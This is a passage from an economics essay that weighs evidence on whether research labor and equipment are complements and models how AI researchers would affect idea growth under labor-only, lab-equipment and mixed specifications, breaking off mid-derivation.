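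## Evidence on how research labor and equipment combine

Two studies use aggregate US data to estimate how easily equipment can replace researchers, and both find that equipment and researchers are complements. They appear to disagree about which has been in short supply. Growiec and colleagues argue that laboratories have had too little capital for their staff. Ekerdt (2024), in *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth*, finds that equipment and other non-labor inputs grew much faster than the research workforce, which suggests that people were the scarcer input. AI researchers could relieve the shortage directly if Ekerdt is right, but if Growiec and colleagues are right, much of the added labor could not be used without more equipment.

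### Patents, workers and capital since 1968

Growiec and colleagues use annual data from 1968 to 2019. They measure ideas by new patent applications rather than total factor productivity, because productivity also changes for reasons other than research. They cite Baqaee and Farhi's estimate that about half of US productivity growth between 1997 and 2015 came from firms with high markups gaining market share. Productivity also falls in some years, but an idea production function cannot yield a negative number of ideas.

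They found no long-running data on who does research, so they measure research labor with a monthly household survey, counting workers in six groups of occupations: scientists, engineers, mathematical and computer occupations, technicians, social scientists and health professionals. These groups include dentists, pharmacists and computer support staff, most of whom do no research. The estimates depend on how fast the series grows, not on its level, so including these workers matters only if it changes the growth rate. Computer occupations hardly existed in the late 1960s, but by the late 2000s they and the mathematical occupations made up about 4 percent of US employment, so part of the growth in measured research labor is the growth of the software industry.

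For research capital, they add up inflation-adjusted research investment by companies and government, and subtract 15 percent of the stock each year for depreciation.

| Series | Average growth per year, 1968–2019 |
|---|---|
| New patent applications | 3.2 percent |
| Patents in force | 2.4 percent |
| Research capital | 3.4 percent |
| Research labor | 2.1 percent |
| Real research wage | 0.8 percent |
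| Real research spending | 3.3 percent |

Patent applications per research worker rose by 1.1 percent a year, but fell by 1.3 percent a year when measured as a percentage of patents in force. In the labor-only equation with λ = 1, these rates imply a φ of about 0.45.

### The two estimating equations

The model is a version of the constant-elasticity formula, with research capital K_R in place of research goods:

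new ideas = [a·(B_S·S)^ρ + (1−a)·(B_K·K_R)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

B_S and B_K are the productivities of research labor and research capital, and both can change over time. The equation has no separate term for the stock of ideas, so if old ideas make new ones easier or harder to find, the effect has to appear in B_S or B_K.

This equation alone says little about the elasticity of substitution, σ, because a rise in patents could come from either input or from the productivity of either. Growiec and colleagues therefore estimate it together with a second equation, which describes how laboratories that minimize costs divide their budgets:

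ln(capital costs / labor costs) = constant + ρ·ln(B_K·K_R / B_S·S)

Suppose capital per worker rises by 10 percent, with both inputs adjusted for productivity. If σ is 0.75, so that ρ = −1/3, the ratio of capital costs to labor costs falls by about 3 percent. The ratio stays the same if σ is 1 and rises if σ is above 1.

Growiec and colleagues calculate capital costs instead of observing them. They multiply the capital stock by a rental rate, which is the real interest rate on ten-year government bonds plus the 15 percent depreciation rate. The rental rate therefore changes only when the real interest rate does. If the interest rate rises from 2 percent to 7 percent, the calculated cost of using the same capital rises by 29 percent.

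A more basic difficulty is the Diamond-McFadden impossibility theorem, which shows that data on inputs, output and prices are not enough to separate the elasticity of substitution, σ, from changes in the relative productivity of the inputs. Economists have to assume something about how productivity changes over time, and their estimate of σ depends on that assumption.

### Estimates from 0.74 to 2.5

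Growiec and colleagues try increasingly flexible assumptions. The table lists the six specifications in which they estimate σ.

| Assumed path of productivity | Estimated σ | Significantly different from 1 at the 5 percent level |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, the same for both inputs | 0.84 | No |
| Labor's growth can speed up or slow down, capital's productivity is constant | 2.53 | No |
| Steady growth, at a different rate for each input | 0.74 | No |
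| Growth of both can speed up or slow down | 0.99 | No |
| Labor grows steadily, capital follows a wave; capital's share set at one-third | 0.79 | Yes |
| The same, with capital's share estimated | 0.76 | Yes |

The headline range of 0.7 to 0.8 comes from the equations in the last two rows. Growiec and colleagues prefer these because they fit the data far better. The other four equations have large errors that persist for years, which suggests that they leave out something important.

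Most of the improvement comes from the wave. US patenting grew slowly until the early 1980s, quickly until the 2000s, and more slowly afterwards. In the preferred specifications, the contributions of labor, capital and labor's productivity are fairly steady, so changes in capital's productivity must explain all three phases. Growiec and colleagues note that the fast phase coincides with the spread of computers and the internet, which universities and research laboratories adopted early.

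That explanation is plausible, but the wave would also reflect anything else that changed the number of patents. Growiec and colleagues suggest that firms may have become more inclined to patent their inventions. If firms began patenting smaller inventions in the 1980s, this would appear in the model as better laboratory equipment. The evidence for complements is therefore considerably weaker than the small statistical errors around 0.79 and 0.76 suggest, because those errors are calculated as if the assumed form of productivity were correct.

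### Robustness tests

Growiec and colleagues repeat the two preferred specifications with different data. They narrow the occupations to scientists, engineers, and mathematical and computer workers, then replace the occupational data with official counts of researchers, and finally leave out government-funded research capital. The table adds the ceiling each estimate implies, which is the largest factor by which labor alone could raise the research input above its level in a typical sample year.

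| Data | σ with capital's share set at one-third | Ceiling | σ with capital's share estimated | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.79 | 67 | 0.76 | 16 |
| Narrower occupations | 0.84 | 270 | 0.81 | 47 |
| Official counts of researchers | 0.69 | 11 | 0.64 | 4.5 |
| Private research capital only | 0.79 | 61 | 0.82 | 270 |

All eight estimates of σ are significantly below 1, so the finding that labor and equipment are complements holds under these changes. But the ceilings range from 4.5 to about 270, so the results are compatible with either a severe or a very loose limit on what AI researchers could add. The official counts are probably closest to the number of people who do research, and they give the lowest ceilings.

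Measuring ideas by the most-cited tenth of patents gives similar results. With data up to 2009, most estimates of σ lie between 0.5 and 0.8. In one of the most flexible specifications, the estimate is 0.84 and not significantly different from 1.

When ideas are measured by growth in total factor productivity, the preferred specifications give a σ of about 0.6, while three simpler ones give almost exactly 1. Here too, whether labor and capital look like complements depends on how freely the productivity of capital can vary.

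### The argument that capital is scarce

Growiec and colleagues conclude that research capital is scarcer than research labor once both are adjusted for productivity. Measured research capital grew 1.3 percentage points a year faster than research labor. However, they estimate that the productivity of research labor rose by 1.1 percent a year, while the underlying trend in the productivity of research capital was −1.6 percent in one preferred specification and −1.3 percent in the other. After these adjustments, labor grew by 3.2 percent a year and capital by about 2 percent.

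The inputs are complements in these estimates, so the one that lags behind limits research. Growiec and colleagues use this to reinterpret Bloom and colleagues' finding that ideas are getting harder to find. Their combined index of the two inputs' productivity moves in a wave around a constant average instead of falling. In their view, finding ideas requires increasingly sophisticated equipment, and laboratories have too little of it. They recommend supporting investment in research capital rather than just hiring more staff. They also see less reason to expect permanent stagnation, because governments and firms can choose to invest more.

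Even on these numbers, the shortage is mild. If the gap between the two trends was 1.4 percentage points a year and σ is 0.79, a 1 percent increase in labor would have raised the number of new ideas by 0.69 percent in 1968 and 0.65 percent in 2019. The effect of the same increase in capital would have risen from 0.31 to 0.35 percent, still less than the effect of labor. This calculation leaves out the wave in capital's productivity, which was large enough to make the shortage noticeably worse in some periods and better in others.

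The argument also depends on measuring ideas by patents. When Growiec and colleagues use productivity growth instead, labor becomes about 2.5 percent less productive each year and capital about 3.5 percent less, much as Bloom and colleagues would expect. Productivity-adjusted labor then shrinks by 0.4 percent a year while productivity-adjusted capital hardly changes, so capital no longer lags behind labor.

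Growiec and colleagues reply that this version measures percentage growth, so it shows only that exponential growth is getting harder to maintain. They also suggest that bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy may keep firms from adopting new technologies. Both points are reasonable, but the first narrows their disagreement with Bloom and colleagues, whose measure of research productivity also uses percentage growth.

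### What the capital series contains

Growiec and colleagues describe research capital as equipment, but their numbers come from research investment series that do not measure equipment. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, publishes these series.

BEA would ideally value research at its market price, but BEA's *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System* (2014) explains that only purchased research has one. Most organizations carry out research for their own use, so the agency values it as the sum of its production costs. Researchers' wages are the largest of these costs, so the investment that Growiec and colleagues add up includes them.

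According to SSTI, a US organization that follows science and technology policy, the accounts count equipment by adding the depreciation of the physical assets used in research to the other costs. Suppose a laboratory pays $8 million in salaries and $2 million for materials in a year, and uses instruments that lose $2 million in value. The accounts record $12 million of research investment, two-thirds of it salaries. If the laboratory then buys a $20 million instrument that lasts ten years, the accounts add $2 million to research investment in each of those ten years as the instrument wears out, and nothing for the purchase itself.

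The series is therefore the accumulated cost of past research. As expected, its growth rate of 3.4 percent is close to the 3.3 percent growth rate of total research spending. The series is also probably too large to measure only laboratories' buildings and machines. It makes up about 8 percent of US nonresidential capital, although research accounts for only about 3 percent of output and most research costs are wages.

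As a result, labor is counted both on its own and as part of measured research capital. If staff costs had been two-thirds of spending and laboratories permanently doubled their staff but bought no new equipment, measured research capital would be 37 percent higher after five years and eventually 67 percent higher. The estimates therefore cannot show directly what happens when labor grows and equipment stays fixed, which is the case that matters for AI.

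The finding of complements could also reflect how much researchers depend on earlier discoveries, because past research spending leaves behind knowledge more than equipment. In that case, σ would describe a dependence that most growth models represent with the spillover exponent φ. A shortage of "capital" would mean too little past research for each current researcher. More researchers, including AI researchers, would then help end the shortage because their work adds to the stock of past research.

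Growiec and colleagues could answer that their method requires only the growth rate of equipment, not its level. If equipment had been a stable share of research costs, total spending would have grown at about the same rate as equipment spending, making the series a usable proxy apart from changes in prices. But stable cost shares would be a problem for the estimate itself, because under the second equation the shares stay constant as capital per worker rises only if σ is 1 or labor's productivity rises just enough to offset the added capital.

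The depreciation rate also raises the question of what the series measures. According to one study that Growiec and colleagues cite on this point, private research may lose value quickly because firms copy one another. Copying reduces the value of a company's knowledge but does not wear out equipment such as microscopes. Growiec and colleagues' tests show that the choice of rate matters little as long as it is constant. With any rate between zero and 40 percent, the series has grown by an average of 6 to 7 percent a year since 1929.

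A depreciation rate that changes over time would matter more. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 working paper from the U.S. Census Bureau, concludes from data on manufacturers between 1976 and 2018 that research must have become obsolete faster. If depreciation had risen from 15 percent to 30 percent over the sample, research capital would have grown by about 2.2 percent a year, hardly faster than labor. However, BEA's figures imply that the depreciation rate has declined since the late 1950s.

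Growiec and colleagues also compare their series with two international databases and find similar growth. This suggests that their arithmetic is sound, but the databases also treat research itself as the asset, so the comparison does not show that any of the series measures equipment.

### Ekerdt's growth accounting

Ekerdt starts from non-labor inputs, which are closer to research goods than the BEA series is. Economists use growth accounting to divide growth in output between labor and capital, and Ekerdt applies it to the idea production function to find how much each input contributed. Non-labor inputs account for at least 77 percent of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s.

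Growth accounting normally weights each input's growth by its share of costs. If non-labor inputs make up one-third of research costs, they can account for 77 percent of the combined growth of inputs only if they grow 6.7 times as fast as the workforce. If they make up half, they need to grow only 3.3 times as fast. If the workforce grew by 2.1 percent a year, as in the data of Growiec and colleagues, non-labor inputs would have had to grow by 14 percent a year in the first case and 7 percent in the second.

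The same calculation, using the growth rates from Growiec and colleagues and a cost share of one-third, attributes only 45 percent to research capital. The two studies evidently measure different things. A series made up largely of past wages should grow more slowly than one that excludes wages, particularly if equipment has become cheaper relative to labor.

Goods would account for a similarly high share of the growth in research input even if the portion of national income spent on research had not risen. Ekerdt shows that a similar pattern would occur on the balanced growth path of a standard semi-endogenous model, where that portion is constant. Suppose the population grows by 1 percent a year, income per person grows by 2 percent, and research takes a constant share of both people and output. The research workforce then grows by 1 percent a year and research goods by 3 percent. If labor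 and goods each make up half of research costs, goods account for 75 percent of the growth in research input.

This accounting divides up growth, so it attributes little to an input that hardly grows, even if that input is essential. If the number of researchers were constant, the method would attribute all the growth in inputs to goods, even if each new instrument was useless without a scientist to run it. The accounting therefore does not show that equipment could have produced those ideas without researchers.

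Ekerdt also shows that a lasting difference between the growth rates of the inputs slows the growth of ideas if the inputs are complements. Suppose research labor grows by 2 percent a year and research goods by 6 percent, with σ = 0.75 and an initial labor share of two-thirds. At first, the combined research input grows by 3.3 percent a year. As goods become more abundant relative to labor, each addition matters less, so growth falls to 2.8 percent after 50 years and 2.5 percent after 100. It keeps falling toward labor's growth rate of 2 percent.

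An economist who assumed constant weights would expect growth to stay at 3.3 percent and might conclude that ideas were getting harder to find. The mix of inputs could therefore explain falling research productivity in a second way, which works in the opposite direction from the one Growiec and colleagues propose. Ekerdt's estimate of the elasticity suggests that the inputs are complements, so this mechanism would apply to the United States.

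### Which input has been holding research back?

Before any adjustment for productivity, non-labor inputs grow faster than labor in both studies. The studies disagree because Growiec and colleagues make that adjustment. In their preferred specifications, the productivity of labor grows 2.4 to 2.7 percentage points a year faster than that of capital, which more than offsets the faster growth of capital. If non-labor inputs outgrew the workforce by 5 points a year, an adjustment of that size would not make capital the scarcer input. But a different capital series would also change the productivity estimates, so the two sets of numbers cannot simply be combined.

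Growiec and colleagues infer from patents and costs that the productivity of research labor rose, but it may not have. If Ekerdt and Wu are right about who moves into research as it expands, the average researcher may have become less able, which would make research labor even scarcer than the number of workers indicates.

Cost shares offer another test. If the inputs are complements and each is paid its marginal product, the input that becomes relatively scarcer accounts for a growing share of research costs. In the example where goods grow by 6 percent a year and labor by 2 percent, labor's share rises from 67 percent to 80 percent in 50 years. If capital becomes the scarcer input, labor's share falls.

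The growth rates that Growiec and colleagues report imply a modest fall in labor's share of research spending. Spending divided by the wage grew by 2.45 percent a year and research labor by 2.10 percent, so the share would have dropped by about a sixth over the period, for instance from 67 percent to 56 percent. This supports their side only weakly, because the labor series includes so many people who do no research. Bloom and colleagues' comparison of the two measures suggests that the share has been fairly stable, which would fit a σ close to 1, or complements whose productivity-adjusted quantities grew at similar rates. It fits less well with a severe and growing shortage of either input.

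For the effects of AI, labor's current share of research costs matters more than its past share. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.75 and the quantity of equipment is fixed, a hundredfold increase in research labor raises the research input 8.5 times when labor's share is 65 percent, and 19 times when it is 80 percent. Benjamin Jones puts the share at about two-thirds, close to the lower of these values.

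Uncertainty about σ matters about as much as uncertainty about labor's share. With labor's share at two-thirds, changing σ from 0.64 to 0.84, roughly the range of the robustness tests, raises the effect of the same hundredfold increase from a factor of about 5.5 to 13. Neither study's estimates are precise enough to distinguish between these outcomes.

### Data that could settle the question

The most useful addition would be a long series on research equipment that excludes salaries. When BEA was still developing its research accounts, *The R&D Production Process* (2006) listed limited data on the makeup of each industry's research costs as a weakness of valuing research by its cost. BEA's *Research and Development Satellite Account Technical Document* (2025) describes new accounts that report research jobs and the compensation for research work separately. Economists can subtract this compensation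 from total research costs to see how much goes to other inputs and whether labor's share is rising or falling.

Studies of how research labor and equipment combine need to convert spending into quantities. Two DNA sequencers built 15 years apart can have the same price but vastly different capabilities. If a price index misses such improvements, it understates the growth of research equipment, and the improvement then appears as productivity growth in the equations. How a study accounts for better equipment therefore determines which input looks scarce.

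Company data could provide more variation than a single national series. Fort and colleagues' panel of US firms includes both research spending and laboratory payroll, so researchers could use it to study how patenting changes when a company's payroll grows but its other research spending does not. A simple comparison would not be enough, because a company with a promising project may hire staff and buy equipment at the same time. The best evidence would come from changes that firms did not choose, such as a new visa rule affecting the supply of scientists or a shortage of a particular instrument.

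*On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital and traditional capital*, a newer study by Jerbashian, estimates substitution in ordinary production, using a panel of European countries. It finds that information technology and intellectual property together are substitutes for labor, while traditional capital is a complement. Intellectual property in the national accounts includes research, so this capital partly overlaps with what Growiec and colleagues measure, yet Jerbashian's result is the opposite of theirs. One reason could be that making goods differs from finding ideas. Another could be that software replaces workers more easily than buildings and machinery do, in which case an average elasticity for all research equipment would hide a large difference between computers and reactors.

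Experiments could separate the effects of research labor and equipment more clearly. A company could give some randomly chosen teams more labor and others more equipment, then compare their results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* proposes randomized trials to measure the elasticity of substitution in AI research, where a company can reassign computing power between teams within a day. Such trials would be much harder to run with telescopes or chemical plants, and results from AI research might not apply to astronomy or chemistry.

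## What AI does to growth under each specification

The simplest way to compare the specifications is to add the same AI to each. Suppose the AI is free and comes from outside the economy. (In reality, firms have to buy AI researchers with output, which creates its own feedback loop.) The AI could multiply research labor, or it could multiply output and leave research labor unchanged.

### Three economies with the same past

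Take three economies with λ = 1 and population growth of 1 percent, in which ideas grow at 0.33 percent a year before AI. The labor-only economy has φ = −2. The lab-equipment economy has a spillover exponent of −3, which implies the same past. The mixed economy uses both inputs, with σ = 0.75 and two-thirds of research costs going to labor:

dA/dt = δ·[a·(A·S)^ρ + (1−a)·R^ρ]^(1/ρ)·A^(−3)

Here research labor S appears as A·S, on the assumption that ideas raise researchers' productivity as fast as they raise output. Before AI, the two inputs therefore grow at the same rate and their cost shares stay constant, roughly as in the US data. The mixed economy thus has the same history before AI as the other two.

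Let M_S be the factor by which AI multiplies research labor. Let M_R be the factor by which it multiplies the research goods that an economy with a given stock of ideas can afford. Both equal 1 before AI. If research takes constant shares of people and output, all three equations reduce to

growth rate of A = δ·M·L / A³

In the labor-only economy M is M_S, and in the lab-equipment economy it is M_R. In the mixed economy, M = [a·M_S^ρ + (1−a)·M_R^ρ]^(1/ρ).

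If M rises once and stays there, the growth of ideas jumps by the same factor. It then falls back as ideas accumulate, and the stock of ideas ends up M^(1/3) times as high as it would have been. If M keeps growing at a rate m, the growth of ideas tends to (n + m)/3.

| Change | Labor-only | Lab-equipment | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research labor rises tenfold, once | Growth jumps to 3.3 percent, then returns to 0.33; ideas and output end 2.15 times as high | No effect | Growth jumps to 1.3 percent, then returns to 0.33; ideas and output end 1.56 times as high |
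| AI raises output tenfold, research labor unchanged | No effect on ideas; output 10 times as high | Growth of ideas jumps to 3.3 percent, then returns to 0.33; ideas end 2.15 times as high, output 21.5 times | Growth of ideas jumps to 0.6 percent, then returns to 0.33; ideas end 1.22 times as high, output 12.2 times |
| Research labor grows 25 percent a year | Growth tends to 8.3 percent | No effect | Growth peaks at 2.1 percent, then returns to 0.33; ideas end 3 times as high |

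If AI multiplied both research labor and output by ten, M would be 10 in all three economies. In each, ideas would end up 2.15 times as high and output 21.5 times as high.

### Ten times as much research labor

In the labor-only economy, ten times as many researchers find ten times as many ideas at first. Growth returns to its old rate only after the stock of ideas has risen by a factor of 10^(1/3), or 2.15. Growth is still 1.8 percent after ten years and 0.7 percent after 50, and the economy takes about 39 years to achieve half of the eventual gain.

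The early gains are larger if growth starts at 2 percent, closer to the US rate. Ideas are 65 percent higher after ten years, compared with 23 percent when growth starts at 0.33 percent. The eventual multiple is 2.15 in both cases.

Adding research labor alone has no effect in the lab-equipment economy. In the mixed economy, M is (2/3·10^(−1/3) + 1/3)^(−3), or 3.8, and its cube root is 1.56. The mixed economy's long-run gain is therefore about half that of the labor-only economy.

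Allowing for duplicated work changes the labor-only result mostly at the start. With λ = 3/4 and the matching estimate of diminishing returns from Bloom and colleagues, tenfold labor initially raises the flow of ideas 5.6-fold instead of tenfold, but the stock of ideas still ends up 2.05 times as high as it would have been without the extra labor.

### Ten times as much output

If AI automates factories and offices but not laboratories, output in the lab-equipment economy rises tenfold directly. With a constant research share, research spending also rises tenfold, so M is 10. The larger research budget yields more ideas, which raise output by another factor of 2.15. In the mixed economy, M is only 1.8, because laboratories have much more equipment but no more people to use it.

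Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* describes a future close to this case. The essay estimates that research has contributed only about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9 percent annual growth in US labor productivity since 1988. It predicts that AI will speed up science mainly by automating work outside research, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. Such automation speeds up science in the lab-equipment economy and, to a smaller extent, in the mixed one, but more infrastructure would have no such effect in the labor-only economy.

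If the estimate of 0.4 points is right, more research would also raise output by less than the table shows, because using a φ of −2 means attributing all productivity growth to research.

Research's share of output may not stay constant either. In some growth models, each innovation makes an earlier one obsolete, so faster innovation leaves inventors less time to profit. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that many of these are lab-equipment models, with capital as the only research input. Growth still does not explode in these models, because firms stop expanding research once innovations arrive too quickly to be profitable. A tenfold rise in output could then raise research spending less than tenfold.

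### Research labor that keeps growing

If research labor grows by 25 percent a year and the population by 1 percent, M grows by 24 percent a year in the labor-only economy, and the growth rate of ideas tends to (1 + 24)/3, or 8.3 percent. Growth of 25 percent is slow compared with AI forecasts. Under the cautious scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI research effort grows fivefold every year.

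| Years after AI research labor starts to grow | Labor-only | Mixed | Lab-equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 percent | 0.33 percent | 0.33 percent |
| 10 | 2.8 percent | 1.2 percent | 0.33 percent |
| 25 | 8.0 percent | 2.1 percent | 0.33 percent |
| 50 | 8.3 percent | 1.3 percent | 0.33 percent |
| 100 | 8.3 percent | 0.6 percent | 0.33 percent |

Growth in the mixed economy speeds up for about 25 years. By then research labor is so abundant that adding more achieves little, and growth falls back towards the rate that research goods allow. Even with unlimited labor, M cannot exceed 27 unless research goods also increase, so the level of ideas ends up three times as high (27^(1/3)). If ideas did not make researchers more productive, growth in a mixed model fitted to recent history would settle at about 0.43 percent instead of 0.33 percent.

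The robustness tests by Growiec and colleagues implied ceilings between 4.5 and about 270 on the research input. Because of diminishing returns, these ceilings correspond to a much narrower range for the eventual stock of ideas, a factor of 1.7 to 6.5. The long-run growth rate is the same across the whole range. It changes only if σ reaches 1, where the ceiling disappears and growth tends to 5.7 percent.

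The labor-only forecast of 8.3 percent also has a weakness, because it assumes that researchers can always divide the work further. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which adding researchers raises growth only up to a fixed maximum, perhaps because some experiments must be done in sequence. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work could limit what millions of virtual researchers achieve. But Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI systems may divide work better than people, because developers can build larger systems instead of just adding separate researchers.

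*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates in a footnote that if growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises growth from 1.5 percent to 19.6 percent, even if ideas never become harder to find. That is just above the tenfold acceleration predicted in the paper. If ideas do become harder to find, it is unclear, according to the same footnote, whether growth would still accelerate that much.

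### When some research tasks do not speed up

AI may speed up some research tasks and leave others unchanged, which a model with a single quantity of research labor cannot represent. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) considers a cancer research project in which half the tasks become instantaneous and free. If the tasks combine as a harmonic mean, which corresponds to σ = 0.5, progress only doubles, because the remaining tasks limit it. Jones expects that AI will be good at proposing ideas and that experimentation will be the bottleneck.

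The doubling assumes that the laboratory puts no more effort into the remaining tasks. The budget in Jones's paper is fixed, so if the two halves of the tasks initially cost the same, the laboratory can use the money saved on one half to double its effort on the other. Progress then quadruples.

The paper considers a laboratory that spends one-third of its budget on machines and materials. If AI made all of these infinitely productive but took over no human tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But much of that spending goes to buildings, microscopes and chemicals. If AI can perform only half of the non-labor tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

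AI helps much more when it takes over human tasks. The table applies Jones's formula for infinitely productive machines. The columns for σ = 0.75 and for the eventual stock of ideas extend the formula to the elasticity and exponents used above.

| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Initial speed-up, σ = 0.5 | Eventual stock of ideas, σ = 0.5 | Initial speed-up, σ = 0.75 | Eventual stock of ideas, σ = 0.75 |
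|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.3 times | 5.1 times | 1.7 times |
| 25 percent | 4 times | 1.6 times | 16 times | 2.5 times |
| 50 percent | 9 times | 2.1 times | 81 times | 4.3 times |
| 90 percent | 225 times | 6.1 times | about 51,000 times | 37 times |

Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. With σ = 0.5, this requires machines to take over about half of all human research tasks, however intelligent they are. If they take over 80 percent, they need to become only about ten times as productive. Jones therefore considers the number of tasks machines can do more important than how well they do a few of them. But with σ = 0.75, the threshold falls to 16 percent of tasks, so this conclusion depends on bottlenecks being as strong as Jones assumes.

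Jones's main evidence for strong bottlenecks is a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which examined how different people's contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The median field had a value near the harmonic mean. Jones argues that the same principles apply to machines, but a weak team member may limit a project more than a scarce instrument does.

Epoch AI's essay lists 14 tasks of medical scientists and classifies six as needing only abstract reasoning, including just one of the five most important. The tasks that require more include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. The count of six understates what AI can take over, since some of the other tasks require planning or working with software rather than manual work. A laboratory without robots would still need people for much of the most important work.

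Jones's multiples all describe the initial speed-up, and the paper notes that the long-run effect is smaller if φ is below 1. With φ = −2, a tenfold speed-up, which is transformative by Jones's definition, eventually leaves the economy with only 2.15 times as many ideas and growth back at 0.33 percent. Jones also argues that a much smaller acceleration would matter enormously over time. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, about the factor of 1.44 above, living standards would be 50 times as high after 150 years. But that requires the acceleration to last. With φ = −2, a one-time speed-up of 44 percent eventually raises the stock of ideas by only 13 percent.

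In Jones and Tonetti's model, where automation covers tasks in both goods production and research, the acceleration also starts slowly. Output is only 4 percent higher in 2040, and 19 percent higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* disputes that slow fields would hold back the whole economy. It argues that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century of progress could happen in a decade even if medicine and particle physics stood still. This argument holds at first but weakens over time, as a footnote in the paper partly acknowledges. Suppose productivity grows by 19 percent a year in one half of the economy and 1 percent in the other, for an average of 10 percent. The fast half's products become cheaper, and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. If the elasticity of substitution between the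 two halves is 0.5, average growth falls to 6.2 percent after ten years and 3.6 percent after 20.

### Spending more on research goods

The pessimistic reading of complements is that, once research labor is abundant, research goods will hold growth at 0.33 percent whatever AI researchers do. But the supply of research goods can change too. With p as the price of research goods relative to other goods, and B as the amount of useful research that each unit of them supports, the quantity that matters is

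effective research goods = B·s·Y / p

A larger research share s, a lower price p and a higher productivity B all raise M_R. When labor is abundant, M is about 27·M_R, so doubling effective research goods in any of these ways eventually yields 26 percent more ideas. Growth changes permanently only if M_R keeps rising. If M_R rises by 10 percent a year, the growth rate of ideas approaches 3.7 percent.

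As in the goods-based model, a higher research share changes only the level of ideas in the long run. If a country spends 3 percent of its output on research, and two-thirds of that goes to labor, research goods are 1 percent of output. Raising the share of research goods to 10 percent would multiply the stock of ideas by 2.15, on top of the threefold gain from abundant labor. Even if the country spent its entire output on research goods, the factor would be only 4.6.

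A large increase in spending on research goods is plausible, because abundant research labor makes those goods more valuable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects companies to invest heavily in equipment as a result. They might first move people into running experiments, perhaps directed by AI scientists, and later replace them with robots.

### Cheaper equipment

A one-time fall in the price of research equipment also changes only the level of ideas. If the price fell by 90 percent, laboratories could buy ten times as much with the same budget, and the level of ideas would end up 2.15 times as high. But unlike the research share, which can't rise forever, the price can keep falling with no obvious limit. If equipment became 10 percent cheaper every year relative to other goods, growth would tend toward roughly 4 percent for as long as the decline lasted.

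However, a fall in the price of research equipment changes the model's growth prediction only if it is faster than in the past. If research equipment has been getting cheaper all along, the estimated exponent of −3 already includes the benefit, so adding the past decline in computer prices to the model would count that benefit twice.

A fall in the price of one kind of equipment may also have little effect. Suppose computing makes up half of a laboratory's non-labor costs and becomes free, while reagents and instruments cost as much as before. By Jones's formula with σ = 0.5, the laboratory's machines and materials become at most four times as productive overall. If research labor is abundant, this raises the eventual stock of ideas by a factor of 1.6, and further progress in computing has no effect.

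The ideas that research produces could also make equipment cheaper. If every 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas lowered the price of equipment by an additional 1 percent, long-run growth would rise from n/3 to n/2, or from 0.33 to 0.5 percent. This change would be permanent but far smaller than the gap between the mixed and labor-only forecasts.

### Better-chosen experiments

AI researchers can raise B by getting more out of each experiment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if experiments are the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful ones and analyzing the results. AI researchers could also reuse old data and, in fields such as materials science and pharmacokinetics (the study of how drugs move through the body), replace some experiments with simulations. Forethought adds that in AI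 research they could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones early.

If such improvements have a limit, B changes only the level of ideas. Forethought gives the skeptic's version of this argument, in which researchers who have fully optimized their experiments still need to run more experiments over time because ideas get harder to find. If perfect planning made every experiment ten times as useful, the level of ideas would end up 2.15 times as high as it would have been otherwise, and growth would return to 0.33 percent.

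But ideas grow faster if additional labor can always improve experiments a little further. Suppose that each tenfold increase in research labor makes experiments 26 percent more useful, so that B rises with the 0.1 power of M_S. If research labor grows by 25 percent a year, B grows by 2.4 percent a year and the growth rate of ideas tends to 1.1 percent, more than three times the pessimistic rate. The average experiment would then have to be about 11 times as useful after a century as it is today. That seems possible in fields that can rely on simulation, but much less likely where researchers have to wait for patients to recover or materials to age.

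Trammell and Korinek suggest that research also needs data from ordinary economic activity, such as data on how products perform in use. Better planning by AI researchers cannot fully replace such data. If the amount of data rises with output, the limit in the lab-equipment specification still applies to research, even if laboratories have all the instruments they want.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes physical inputs in one of its calculations, and the result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ. The paper gives cognitive labor a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs a weight of 0.3, with σ = 1. If physical inputs stay fixed, a ten-million-fold increase in AI research effort raises the research input about 79,000-fold, far more than the roughly 600-fold increase the paper considers necessary for a century of progress in a decade. In the mixed economy with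 σ = 0.75, the same increase in effort raises the research input only 26-fold.

A 26-fold increase would be enough for a fast start, since by the paper's estimates the research input has to rise 21.5-fold to make progress ten times as fast. Maintaining that pace then requires the input to grow by 40 percent a year. With research labor already near its ceiling, nearly all of that 40 percent would have to come from research goods, in addition to the growth in research budgets that new ideas make possible. Better experiments and a higher research share could provide it for a few years. Sustaining it for a decade would require equipment to become much cheaper every year, or AI to expand goods production almost as quickly as it expands research labor.

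## When AI researchers are bought with output

AI researchers are programs that run on chips and electricity, which the economy has to produce. A model that takes the supply of AI researchers as given leaves out a feedback loop in which new ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more computing, and the computing runs more AI researchers. With this loop, research depends on output even if researchers are its only input, much as it does in the lab-equipment specification.

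### Researchers without a rising wage

Human researchers' wages rise with the stock of ideas, so a constant share of output always hires the same fraction of the population. The price of AI researchers doesn't have to follow wages. If one unit of output pays for q AI researchers for a year, and the economy spends a share s of its output on them, their number is

S = q·s·Y = q·s·A·L

Output is still Y = A·L here, because people make the goods. If AI has replaced all human researchers, substituting this S into the labor-only equation gives

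dA/dt = δ·(q·s·L)^λ·A^(φ+λ)

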